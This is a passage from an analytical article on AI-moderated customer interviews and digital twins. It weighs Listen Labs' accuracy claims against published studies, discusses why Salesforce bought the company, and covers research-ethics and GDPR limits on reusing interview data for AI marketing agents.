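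A better screening question greatly reduces fraud. If the impostors have to guess among ten industries, about 10 of the 100 will pass, the filter will admit one of those, and the fraudulent share will fall to about 2%. But this works only while the right answer stays secret, and the managers at Op4G and Slice gave their ants instructions for answering such questions.

One Listen Labs marketing page promises "zero fraud guaranteed", which no filter that makes mistakes can deliver. The company's offer to replace bad interviews free of charge is useful, but it covers only those that Quality Guard or the client notices. If an impostor fools both, the interview stays in the results and the client pays for it.

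## Digital twins: simulating what customers would say

In customer research, a digital twin is an AI simulation of a particular customer or group, built from data about real people. A client can ask it questions that nobody has asked those people. Listen Labs sells a version called Listen Twins, which gives a client a panel of 100 or more twins, each representing one person. Salesforce said in September that such simulations would help teams and AI agents compare ideas before testing them on customers.

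On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sonya Huang asked Wahlforss why a company couldn't simply tell ChatGPT to answer as a grumpy 35-year-old software engineer. A company can do this, but the persona is invented from a description, so there is no real engineer whose answers researchers can compare with ChatGPT's. A digital twin has a real counterpart, and researchers can ask both the same question.

A statistical forecast predicts a number, such as next month's headphone sales, from past figures. It needs past results for something similar and doesn't give reasons in words. A model trained on behavioral data learns from what many people have bought, clicked or watched, as an online shop's recommendation system does. It may predict the next purchase well without any record of what the buyers thought.

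Products often mix these methods. Listen Labs builds each twin from an interview but adds the client's own customer data, personas and earlier studies.

### From a transcript to an answer

The invented software tester in the headphone study preferred the trail ad, but said the office ad would be better without the man who explains the headphones to the engineer. The simplest way to build her twin is to store her transcript with facts such as her age and job. When the client has a new question, the software sends a language model the transcript, an instruction to answer as she would, and the question with any answer options. The model itself does not change. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built twins this way in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, using a Google Gemini model that could also process the images and videos they wanted reactions to.

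Suppose the headphone maker films a third ad, in which the engineer explains the headphones to the man. The tester has never seen it, but she complained about the reverse, so the transcript almost contains the answer. At other times the model has to combine the transcript with general knowledge. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, although the participant never said so.

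If the client asks what the tester would pay for the headphones, her transcript contains almost no relevant information. The model can still produce a price based on whatever it has learned about young women in technology, and that answer may sound just as much like her as one drawn from her interview.

The software repeats the process for everyone on the panel and counts the answers. Listen Labs' twins do not talk to each other. Wahlforss said some competitors' twins do, but he was skeptical of this because errors can compound. Listen Labs also further trains its models on interviews and uses retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model.

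### Three measures of accuracy

A vendor can use "accuracy" to mean any of three measures: how closely each twin's answers match those of the person it simulates, how closely the twins as a group match the people as a group, or the individual score adjusted for how consistently people answer.

To see how the adjusted score works, suppose a woman answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its relative accuracy is 68% divided by 80%, or 85%.

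The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin can hardly predict answers that the person herself gives almost at random. But the twin was still wrong on 32 questions, and 85% is easy to misread as 15 errors in 100. The score also depends on how consistently the person answers. If she had repeated only 60 of her answers, a twin that matched 51 would also have scored 85%.

Digital twins can match a group's overall results exactly even when their predictions for individuals are wrong. In this example, 60 of 100 women prefer the trail ad, and so do 60 of their twins, but those may not be the twins of the same 60 women.

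| | Twin prefers trail ad | Twin prefers office ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman prefers trail ad | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Woman prefers office ad | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this worst possible case, only 20 twins match their own person. About 52 would match if the twins' preferences had nothing to do with the women's. The twins would still be useful to a client that only wants to pick the more popular ad, but not to one that wants to show each ad to the women who like it. The errors also happened to cancel out here, and they may not on the next question.

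Some studies instead report a correlation, which shows whether the twins' answers put people in the right order. Suppose two people rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins' ratings are 3 and 5, each is off by one point, but together they show who gave the higher rating. If both twins' ratings are 3, each is still off by one point, but they show no difference between the two people.

### The main tests

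Park and colleagues ran the best-known test. They had an AI conduct scripted voice interviews with 1,052 American adults, each lasting about two hours, about their lives and views. The participants also completed surveys and behavioral experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. The surveys included the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running study of American attitudes. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the GSS, and the figure became a standard reference for the industry.

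The team revised the paper in November 2026, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations built from interviews now matched 69.4% of people's GSS answers. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations' relative accuracy was about 87%. Simulations given only demographic facts such as age and gender matched 60.4%, for a relative accuracy of 76%. Interviews therefore added 11 points to the relative accuracy achieved with demographics alone.

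*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reported much weaker results. The team started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and views. Twins built from this dataset had achieved a raw accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88% in an earlier test. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy and hiring by algorithm, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

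Accuracy here measures how close each twin's answer was to the person's, rather than whether the two matched exactly. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin's answer of 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one of six possible points and scores 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 62.9% for random answers and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

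Deng and colleagues ran the test closest to Listen Labs' business. They recruited American homeowners through Prolific and randomly assigned them to an AI-led interview about windows and doors (139 people) or fixed questions answered aloud (154). Everyone then rated two mailers and two commercials from a real manufacturer, and ranked two sets of marketing claims. The researchers had the participants' digital twins predict these reactions, which they had kept out of the twins' data.

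The table shows results from the three studies. The GSS column shows exact matches and the other two show closeness, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| What the model received | GSS answers | 19 new studies | Mailers and commercials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | – | 73.4% | – |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 74.8% | – |
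| AI-led interview | 69.4% | – | 74.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | – | – |

Personal data added 9 to 12 points on the General Social Survey, but only 0.2 points in the 19 studies and 1.2 points for the mailers and commercials. Both smaller gains could be due to chance. Twins built from the fixed questions scored 74.2% on the same mailers and commercials, so the AI's follow-up questions made no measurable difference.

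For the marketing claims, the twins built from AI-led interviews ranked about two-thirds of the pairs the same way as the person they simulated. Guessing would get half right, and twins built from demographics alone did nearly as well as those built from interviews.

### Why the results differ

The subject of the questions probably matters most. The interviews in the Park study covered family, work, religion and politics, as does the GSS. Even after the team removed duplicate questions, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. An interview about replacing windows provides far less information about how someone will react to a particular commercial.

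Deng and colleagues tested this by giving each twin its person's reaction to one commercial and having it predict their reaction to the other. They did the same with the mailers. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.7%, almost four times the gain from the whole interview. The headphone maker would probably learn more about its next ad by asking women about a previous ad than about their lives.

People and twins also seem to reach their answers differently. Deng and colleagues had a language model grade explanations from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical). People's explanations of the mailers averaged 1.31 and their twins' averaged 2.18. A woman may dislike the office ad within two seconds, while her twin weighs the product features, the price and everything she said about her job. An interview may widen this gap, because it mostly collects considered accounts of past decisions.

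Peng and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call hyper-rationality. Their twins showed perfect knowledge on questions with right answers. They also failed to show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option changes which of the original ones people pick. Retailers use these effects when they set prices, so relying on a twin that lacks them could lead to bad decisions about a product range.

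The twins reproduced the result of a well-known experiment on default options but not that of a new version, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the original. Tests based on published experiments can therefore overstate how well twins would predict reactions to a client's unreleased product.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In their 2024 paper, Park and his team calculated correlations across the questions each person answered, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Almost everyone likes free delivery more than hidden fees, so a twin that reflects this will score well across questions even if it doesn't capture how customers differ.

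The language model may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and got no better results from several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Their twins answered more like the generic model, which had no personal information, than like the real people. By contrast, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, and their simulations based on both interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. Deng and colleagues used one of Google's smaller models, and a stronger one might have made better use of the interviews.

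Better data and models can also reduce bias. Twins in the Peng study were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which would be a problem for a discount retailer studying lower-income shoppers. In the revised Park study, the accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. The remaining gap was no larger than the difference between the groups in how consistently people repeated their own answers.

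### Predicting what a group will say

Most companies care more about how customers respond as a group than about any one customer, and simulations are sometimes better at predicting the group's response. In 2025, researchers from Colgate-Palmolive and the data-science consultancy PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with about 9,300 real responses to 57 surveys on personal care products. Language models tend to pick unrealistically similar numbers when asked how likely they are to buy something, so the researchers had the model answer in a sentence. They then compared that sentence with reference sentences for each point on the rating scale to convert it into a spread of ratings.

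The simulated shoppers matched the human data 90% as well as the human data could have matched itself. This is again a relative score, and it measures how well the method ranked the products by average appeal. It doesn't measure how well the method predicts individual answers, because the shoppers were demographic personas, not twins of interviewed people. Toothpaste and similar products are also well covered in a language model's training data, and the method might do worse on a truly new product.

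*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that simulates survey answers without interviews or records of individuals. On new questions from kinds of survey it had already seen, the model was slightly more accurate than two simpler methods. About 4.5% of its answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for the national figures.

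Other group results are less encouraging. In the Peng study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Asking 8 to 10 real people chosen at random would give roughly the same error. Adding more twins would not help much, because they share the same biases. The twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a twin panel could miss a small group of customers who hate the product.

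Twins can also exaggerate the difference between two options. Park and colleagues ran their simulations through five social science experiments. Even the simulations built from interviews and surveys typically overestimated the effects almost fivefold, while those built from demographics alone overestimated them about eightfold. But they ranked the five effects in nearly the right order. If the same holds for advertising, twins could help a company choose which of several ads to test further, but their estimates of how much better the winner is would be unreliable.

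### Listen Labs' backtests and the 93% figure

A backtest checks a simulation against real answers or outcomes that were kept out of its data. Wahlforss told Sequoia Capital that Listen Labs removes a question from an interview, has the simulation predict the answer and compares the prediction with the real answer. He said accuracy reached 95% "in some cases" but didn't say which questions those were. The choice of questions matters because a program that always predicts yes would be 95% accurate on a question that 95% of people answer yes to.

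Removing one question can also leave clues to its answer elsewhere in the transcript. If Listen Labs removed the tester's choice between the two headphone ads but kept her complaint about the man, her twin could easily predict her choice. When Deng and colleagues gave twins this kind of clue, the person's own explanation of a ranking, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 69% to 81%. A fairer backtest would be to remove everything on the subject, or to go back to the person later with something new.

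Listen Labs also asks its simulations nonsensical questions, such as the name of a participant's dog, to check whether they decline to answer when they lack the information. The test is useful because a client can easily spot an absurd answer but not an unsupported, plausible one about price. However, a dog's name is obviously missing from an interview, and it is much harder for software to detect that an interview about headphones doesn't support a prediction about headphone subscriptions.

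Each answer from a Listen Twin includes its reasoning, a quotation from the interview and a confidence score. Listen Labs says a twin "won't guess beyond its scope". To show that the scores are reliable, the company could publish how often twins are right at each confidence level. Answers with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten.

The company's main accuracy claim is that the twins' answers "matched the distribution of real people's answers with 93% accuracy". This figure compares the answers of groups, although the company promises that the product will predict what each person will do. Listen Labs did not publish the questions, the number of people or the formula for calculating accuracy.

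If 93% means that 7% of the answers would have to change, the score may or may not be impressive. Suppose real women prefer the trail ad by 53% to 47%. Twins that prefer the office ad by 54% to 46% would score 93% and still pick the wrong ad. The European simulation was off by less than 7% without any interviews, and so were the plain national figures, although the questions were different. But two random groups of 100 real people would match each other only about 94% on average on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so 93% could be close to the best possible score for a panel of that size.

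Listen Labs has itself published a criticism of such numbers. Rao (2026) argues in *AI-Moderated Research Accuracy* that vendors' claims of "90%+ accuracy" for AI interviews are not enough to justify spending money, because they lack denominators, benchmarks and methods. The company announced the 93% figure five days after the article's stated last update. An earlier Listen Labs article, *AI Moderated Research Accuracy*, had claimed more than 90% accuracy for the company's own interviews.

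Wahlforss was more cautious in the podcast. He had used a simulation of Listen Labs' customers to choose among 100 titles for a conference talk. The winner scored twice as high as the runner-up, but he said he did not know whether the result was correct. He also showed the simulation and ChatGPT one successful talk and one unsuccessful talk. Only the simulation picked the successful one, which a random guess would do half the time.

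He recommended simulation for small decisions, such as the tagline on a small billboard, and real interviews for large ones, such as a Super Bowl ad. The October press release also advises a full study for major "go/no-go decisions", but it lists whether to enter a new market, itself a major decision, as an example of a question for twins. Twins also go out of date, as archived interviews do, so Listen Labs has to keep adding new interviews.

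### Simile and Aaru

Simile, the rival that investors valued at $2 billion in July, grew out of research by Park and his colleagues. Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang co-founded the company and co-wrote the study, so they have a financial interest in the method, though their revised paper reports its weaknesses in detail.

Simile interviews people when it builds its models, but it does not need a new interview for each client question. ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale* (2026), a summary of a conversation with the company, describes three kinds of data: long interviews in which participants tell their life stories, purchase histories and similar records that show what people do, and randomized experiments that show how behavior changes when one thing, such as a price, changes. In some of these experiments, participants buy items in an online store and receive them,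 so their choices have real consequences.

The company further trains its own models on this data, including tens of thousands of experiments registered by other researchers. Some of its models simulate individuals and others whole populations. Park said that ordinary language models are trained to be rational, while Simile wants models that make the same mistakes as people.

The revised Park study offers some support for special training. A much smaller open model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same GSS questions matched 75.2% of answers, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a client with a new product has no earlier answers about it to train on. Training also did not fix hyper-rationality in the study's economic games.

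Simile advertises the 85% figure from 2024 and says leading general models reach only 20% to 60%. It is unclear whether those lower scores are also adjusted for people's consistency; if not, the comparison exaggerates the gap. In the revised study, a general model also did well once it had the interviews, which suggests that much of Simile's advantage would come from its data. ZenML also mentions 85% to 99% accuracy against focus groups, again without a method that outsiders could check.

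Aaru simulates whole populations. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that the startup generates thousands of AI agents from public and proprietary data. It is unclear from that description how much of the data comes from identifiable people, or whether any agent represents one of them. An agent without a real counterpart may still help predict a group's answers, but nobody can check its answers against a real person's. Clients would have to judge Aaru by comparing its group predictions with later surveys, sales or votes.

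### Whether interviews are the best data

Wahlforss said Listen Labs had tried building simulations from credit card spending, purchases and other behavior, and found that interviews worked best, but he gave no figures. He said this was because an interview can go off on tangents and language models have little clean data on how particular kinds of people think.

The published studies support a weaker claim. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys predicted GSS answers equally well, and the two together did better than either alone. Interviews helped more with questions about background, work and religion, and surveys with questions about attitudes. So a company that already has long customer surveys may gain little by replacing them with interviews, but could gain by adding some.

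The interviews also don't need to be long. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7%, so the facts mattered more than the person's way of speaking. A few well-chosen questions could plausibly provide most of the accuracy of a long interview, as Listen Labs claims for its "Keystone Questions", though the company has not said what they are.

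Rao reports that the AI's ability to ask follow-ups, which is what Listen Labs mainly sells, did not help the twins of Deng and colleagues at all. The follow-ups were valuable for finding customer needs, though. With a budget of about $5,000 for each method, the AI-led interviews uncovered 238 distinct needs, compared with 188 for fixed questions and 109 for professional human interviewers, who cost about five times as much per interview. An interview can reveal that customers worry about installation and still be poor at predicting how one of them will rate a commercial.

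Outset, which also sells digital twins, argues in *introducing digital twins* that multiple-choice tests are too easy, because picking one of four answers is simpler than reasoning as a person would. It says it grades its twins on long, open answers. Deng and colleagues also compared open answers and again found no advantage for AI-led interviews; the twins built from fixed questions were slightly closer to what people wrote.

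None of these studies compared interviews with purchase records, so they can't confirm or refute Wahlforss's claim about card spending. The nearest evidence is from five economic games played for real money in the Park study. Interviews did not improve the predictions. The simulations were off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone, while participants who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Dividing money with a stranger is not much like shopping, but the result suggests that what people say about themselves is a better guide to their opinions than to what they do with their money.

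## Why Salesforce wanted it, and the limits on using interview data

In its September announcement, Salesforce said Listen Labs' findings would provide "actionable insights for decision-makers" and "context for agents at scale". Research agencies have long sold such insights, in reports that a marketing manager might use to decide what to do about customers. Using the findings as context for AI agents is newer. An agent's context is the text its language model receives along with a task, which might include a customer's order history or the company's refund rules. If it also included what customers had said in interviews, the agent could draw on that in every email it wrote. "At scale" presumably means that many agents could do this at once, without a manager reading the interviews first.

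According to The Next Web, Business Insider reported a more commercial aim, which was for Listen Labs to help Agentforce understand what customers think and suggest what they might buy. But participants agree to be interviewed for research, and the research industry's rules forbid using the interviews to sell to them.

Salesforce has not published a fuller argument, but its stated aims depend on four claims: customer records show what people did but not why, interviews supply the reasons, AI agents work better with those reasons, and Salesforce gains more by owning the company that collects them than by partnering with it.

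### What customer records leave out

Customer records are mostly lists of events. The headphone maker's CRM system may show that a woman bought a pair in March, opened two emails and returned the headphones in April, but it probably doesn't show that they pinched her ears.

But many companies also keep support chats, recordings of sales calls and notes on returns, which come from real customers and often contain the reason. Salesforce had earlier bought another startup, Momentum, to make more use of them. Momentum's software captures conversations from services such as Zoom and Google Meet and passes what it finds to Salesforce's agents, according to the Italian trade site LineaEDP. Steve Fisher, Salesforce's chief product officer, justified that purchase in nearly the same terms as the Listen Labs purchase, saying that agents need context from every meaningful interaction.

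Customer records leave out people who never contacted the company. A woman who returns her headphones may explain why, but one who viewed the product page and bought a competitor's pair will not. The company can still interview her through a research panel. The claim that records don't explain customers' choices is therefore strongest for lost and potential customers, and weaker for those who call or write.

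Interviews do turn up reasons that companies had missed, as Deng and colleagues' study of window buyers showed. But people can only report reasons they are aware of. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair farthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and hardly anyone accepted that the position had mattered.

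An AI interviewer that kept asking those shoppers to explain would have collected longer explanations that were just as wrong. The software tester in the headphone study gave a more reliable account because she knew the man explaining the headphones had annoyed her. If the music had swayed her without her noticing, no follow-up question would have revealed it.

### A marketing agent with interview findings

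Salesforce already sells agents that could use such findings. Marketers give its Marketing Goals Agent a goal, a budget and limits on what it may do alone, according to destinationCRM's *Salesforce Launches AI Marketing Agents*. The agent then chooses the content, channel, audience and timing of each message, and adjusts them as results come in.

Suppose the headphone maker tells such an agent to sell headphones to past customers by email. Without interviews, the agent has purchase records and the results of earlier emails. A picture from the trail ad drew more clicks than one from the office ad, so the agent sends everyone the trail picture.

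Now the company adds the findings of its 60 interviews to the agent's context. Fourteen women objected to the man in the office ad, and some who don't run found the office closer to their own lives. The agent could produce a third email showing the engineer alone at her desk, and test it on a few thousand customers before choosing. Click data would not have suggested that picture, because nobody had sent it yet. The test would also protect the company if the women were wrong about what they would like.

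The agent still has to decide who should get the new email. The finding concerns women who work in technology and don't run, but a headphone maker rarely knows its customers' jobs or hobbies. The agent would have to guess, for example by treating anyone who bought a sports armband as a runner. Each wrong guess makes the interviews less useful.

Findings also lose their caveats when they are summarized for an agent. A researcher who reads the full report can see that the panel contained too many runners, or that the interviews took place before a price rise, but an agent given a one-line summary may apply it to every customer and repeat the mistake in 100,000 emails. Listen Labs tells clients to check a report's main claims against the data before sharing it, but an agent that acts on the report directly skips that step unless someone builds it in.

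A company could test whether the findings help by giving them to only one of two otherwise identical agents, assigning customers to the agents at random, and comparing sales. If 2% of customers bought from the agent without the findings and 2.3% bought from the agent with them, the company would need about 37,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If each sale earned $60 in profit, that small gain would add 18 cents per recipient, and a $40,000 study would pay for itself after about 220,000 emails. These numbers are invented, but the idea probably suits Salesforce's largest customers much better than a small shop.

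It is plausible that agents act better with interview findings, but no such test of Listen Labs' findings appears to be public. The company's standard contract may discourage clients from running one. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), dated February 6, bars clients from using its software for "evaluation, benchmarking or other comparative analysis" without written consent.

### Owning the supplier

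Salesforce didn't need to buy Listen Labs to connect the two companies' products. Listen Labs already offered an interface that let other software use its services, and its contract allowed clients to link it to other companies' products and pass data between them. The headphone maker could have sent its findings to a Salesforce agent that way.

Salesforce depends on outside suppliers for things that are more central to its business than customer interviews. On December 2, it introduced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets people use Salesforce's customer data within OpenAI's ChatGPT (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). It has similar arrangements for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The comparison is imperfect because Salesforce could hardly buy OpenAI, but these arrangements show that a close partnership can work without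 ownership.

Owning Listen Labs lets Salesforce decide which features it builds first, include interviews in a Marketing Cloud subscription and keep the profit. It also prevents a competitor from buying Listen Labs and cutting off Salesforce's access. These advantages matter most if Salesforce plans to build interviews deeply into its own products. If agents only need to read finished reports, a partnership would have served them nearly as well for far less money.

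Listen Labs also lost its neutrality when Salesforce bought it. Microsoft, one of its clients, sells a CRM system that competes with Salesforce's. Companies use interviews to test unannounced products, so Microsoft now has to consider whether it wants a competitor's subsidiary to run its interviews. Listen Labs' contract obliges it to keep clients' data confidential, and a leak to its new owner would badly harm both companies. Cautious clients can still leave, but subscriptions renew automatically unless the client gives notice at least 30 days before its term ends, so any departures would probably be spread over the coming year.

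### Talent, growth and defence

Salesforce may also have wanted the people, since Benioff has praised the talent that its acquisitions brought in. In June, just before it announced the Fin purchase, Salesforce told staff about new job cuts. A California filing listed 86 lost positions, and Mint reported that they included roles in the AI and Marketing Cloud divisions. Since Salesforce was cutting these jobs while buying AI startups, it probably wanted particular skills more than a larger staff.

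Buying Listen Labs to increase revenue growth is a weaker explanation. Salesforce expects its revenue to grow by 11% to 12% this fiscal year, with slightly more than three percentage points coming from Informatica. Listen Labs' estimated revenue of $30 million a year is less than 0.1% of Salesforce's, so it would have to become many times larger to matter to growth.

Fear of AI rivals explains more of Salesforce's interest in the purchase. Mint reported that investors worry new AI tools will reduce demand for traditional software subscriptions. Salesforce sells many of its subscriptions by the seat, one for each employee who uses the software, so a client may need fewer if AI agents take over part of the work. Benioff told analysts on December 2 that seats are "durable", but investors have been less confident. According to The Business Times, the shares had fallen 27% in 2026 by that day's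 close, after falling 21% in 2025. The combined loss over the two years is about 42%.

Listen Labs gives Salesforce a product whose sales don't depend on how many people a client employs, because clients can buy credits and spend them on research. The product also provides fresh information about customers, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks. That advantage may not last, since an AI company can build its own interviewer, as Anthropic did.

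This defensive motive helps explain why Salesforce bought so many AI companies in 2026, but it would apply to almost any successful AI startup. The idea of supplying agents with customers' reasons better explains why it chose a customer-research startup.

Salesforce announced more than 10 acquisitions during the year, according to The Business Times, and several involve conversations between companies and their customers. Momentum's software analyzes sales calls and meetings, while Fin answers customers' questions. Braze personalizes marketing messages. *Salesforce to acquire marketing automation provider Braze for $5.66B* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that agreement on October 20. Two weeks later, Salesforce agreed to buy Cresta, whose AI works in customer service, for a reported $2.7 billion. Listen Labs fits this group as the company that starts conversations in order to learn something.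 Other purchases don't follow this pattern, including m3ter, a billing startup listed by The Next Web, and Rune, a military AI developer mentioned by the Swiss financial site cash.ch (2026).

### The rule against selling to participants

The best-known research ethics code comes from ESOMAR, an international association of researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce. The 2016 edition of the ICC/ESOMAR code required researchers to keep research clearly separate from other activities, including advertising and direct marketing aimed at participants. The two organizations have since revised it, but the principle is decades old. British researchers call the worst violation "sugging", meaning selling under the guise of research.

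Most companies pay for research to help them sell more, and the code allows that. For example, the headphone maker may cut the man from its ad because 14 women disliked him, but it may not take one of those women's names from the study and send her an offer based on what she said.

Researchers have a practical reason for this rule as well as an ethical one. People answer strangers' questions partly because they expect nothing to follow. If interviews often led to sales messages, fewer people would take part and those who did would be more guarded, even in studies by companies that followed the rules. If people open up to an AI, as Wahlforss claims, the rule matters more, because candid answers are more useful to a seller.

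The code binds only those who have signed up to it, directly or through a national association, and a software company can operate without doing so. Traditional research also protected participants because an agency often held their names and gave its client a report without them, so the client could not easily match an answer to a customer. Salesforce now owns both the interviewing software and the system in which clients keep their customer records. If the headphone maker invites women from its own customer list, an email address is enough to connect an interview with a purchase history. Salesforce has not said that it will make this connection, but doing so would involve little technical difficulty, so participants depend on contracts and law for protection.

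### What Listen Labs has promised

Listen Labs' *Study Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers the people it interviews, dates from February 24, seven months before the agreement with Salesforce. No later version was found. Under the policy, Listen Labs does not sell participants' personal data, or use or share it for targeted advertising. It shares the data only with the client that commissioned the study, service providers such as cloud hosts and, where the law requires, the authorities. Clients may use the data only for "authorized research purposes".

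An agent that used the tester's answers to choose an ad for her would break those promises. But a client can get around them by replacing Listen Labs' usage rules with its own, as long as it shows participants the new rules before the interview. A participant who clicks past a long page of terms could then agree to more than she realizes.

Salesforce gets no special access as the new owner. Listen Labs' *Privacy Policy* for website visitors and clients allows the company to share their data in a merger or sale, but the policy for participants has no such clause. If Listen Labs continues as a separate legal company under Salesforce, as is common after a purchase, it remains bound by its promises. Salesforce could still store the interviews as a service provider, but could not use them for its own commercial purposes.

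Listen Labs can change the policy, but it has promised to notify participants of important changes and to ask for their consent again where the law requires it. The policy contains nothing about digital twins. Participants learn that the company will analyze their responses "to provide insights" for the client, but few would understand this to mean that a simulation of them might answer questions for years afterwards.

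Other companies have set clearer limits. When Anthropic ran interviews in December 2025, it told participants that their answers would not go into Claude's memory, the feature that recalls earlier conversations, or be used to personalize later chats. Salesforce could make the same promise about Agentforce. People recruited through the Respondent panel can decline an AI-led interview on a consent screen, and Respondent keeps recordings for at most three years, according to its *Session Privacy Notice*. Listen Labs lets each client decide how long to keep recordings.

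### European law on reuse

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes part of this research ethic law for interviews with people in the European Union. A company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, what interviewees could expect, how it might affect them, how sensitive the data is, and what safeguards the company applies.

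Suppose the tester lives in Berlin and agreed to an interview about two ads. The headphone maker wants its agent to use her complaint about the office ad to choose which products to offer her. She expected her answers to be used for research, but they would now shape personal sales messages. Her interview may also reveal more than she planned, such as a hearing problem, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The company would almost certainly need to ask her permission for this new use. Even if she agreed, she could object to direct marketing at any time, and the company would then have to stop.

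The regulation gives companies more freedom to reuse personal data for statistical purposes, provided they apply suitable safeguards. European regulators accept in their guidance that these purposes can include market research. But the GDPR's preamble describes a statistical result as one that isn't used to support decisions about a particular person. A company that reused old interviews under this exception would have a weak legal argument if its agent then used the result to decide what to offer a named customer.

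A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, that duty began on August 2, 2026. Listen Labs should have little difficulty complying, because the summary of its policy opens by calling the study an AI-powered research interview. Companies that use software to read emotions from faces or voices must also tell the people concerned, which would cover Listen Labs' emotion feature. Neither duty determines where the answers may go afterwards, and a participant who knows she is speaking to an AI may still not expect it to pass her remarks to a sales agent.

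Listen Labs' choice of data protection officer could cause regulatory problems in Europe. Its February policy names Juengermann, who was also chief technology officer. Under the GDPR, the officer may hold other posts only if they create no conflict of interest, and regulators have warned against appointing senior managers who decide how a company uses data. The rule applies only to companies that must have such an officer, and Listen Labs is probably one of them because of the scale of its interviewing. Salesforce could easily fix this by appointing someone else.

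### Whether pooled findings solve the problem

Salesforce has a good reply to most of this. A marketing agent can usually work from a general finding, such as that many women disliked the man in the ad, and seldom needs one woman's answers. That finding contains no personal data if nobody can trace it back to the women interviewed. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous information, and the ICC/ESOMAR code has never stopped clients from acting on general findings. If agents receive only pooled results, "context for agents" can be ordinary market research read by software instead of people.

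The table applies Listen Labs' terms from February 2026 to the headphone study.

| Use of the interviews | Position under the terms |
|---|---|
| The client's staff read the findings and recut the ad | Allowed, since this is the purpose of the study |
| The client's agent writes emails based on pooled findings | Probably allowed, if nobody can identify a participant |
| The agent uses the tester's own answers to choose an offer for her | Not allowed, unless the client showed her different terms first |
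| Salesforce combines findings from several clients | Not allowed without the clients' agreement |
| Salesforce trains AI models on clients' recordings | Not allowed without the clients' agreement |

Pooling answers protects people less when the group is small. Listen Labs has interviewed 20 doctors across eight countries, or two to three per country on average. A finding about "cancer specialists in Portugal" could identify one person, especially if it includes a quotation. Removing names doesn't solve this, and video clips can identify people in a study of any size. Listen Labs' policy lets it use "aggregated, de-identified, or anonymized" data to improve its platform, but the three terms mean different things. A transcript without a name is de-identified, but a client that knows its customers may recognize the speaker from her job and her complaint. European law would still treat that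 transcript as personal data.

Digital twins are the hardest case because each one represents a single person. A panel of 100 twins can produce a pooled result, just as 100 interviews can. But if the headphone maker built a twin of the tester and linked it to her customer record, its agent could try ten offers on the twin and send her the one the twin accepted. The agent would be using her interview to sell to her, even without quoting it. Published evidence suggests that the twin's predictions would often be wrong about individuals, which makes the practice less tempting commercially but doesn't make it fair.

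A participant can also ask Listen Labs to delete her data. If her twin is a stored transcript that a language model reads before each answer, deleting the transcript removes the twin. But if the company has trained a model on her interview, retraining the model may be the only practical way to remove the interview's influence.

The client contract limits what Salesforce can do with this material. The headphone maker owns its recordings and the findings drawn from them. Listen Labs may use them only to provide its service, and may not train AI models on them. Under these terms, Salesforce cannot combine millions of interviews into general knowledge about consumers for every client's agents. Each client's agents can learn only from that client's own studies, which makes the purchase less valuable than the total number of interviews might suggest.

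In the December results, Benioff said that one of Salesforce's three main product areas "learns from every agent interaction". He was speaking of Salesforce's AI in general, and Listen Labs' contract would not allow it to learn from clients' interviews unless the clients agreed. Listen Labs has said that it further trains its simulation models on interviews, but it has not explained which ones. It may have used interviews it paid for itself, or ones whose clients had agreed to different terms. Clients may well accept such terms if they get better simulations in return. Participants would not be part of that negotiation, although the GDPR would still protect those in Europe.

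### After the closing

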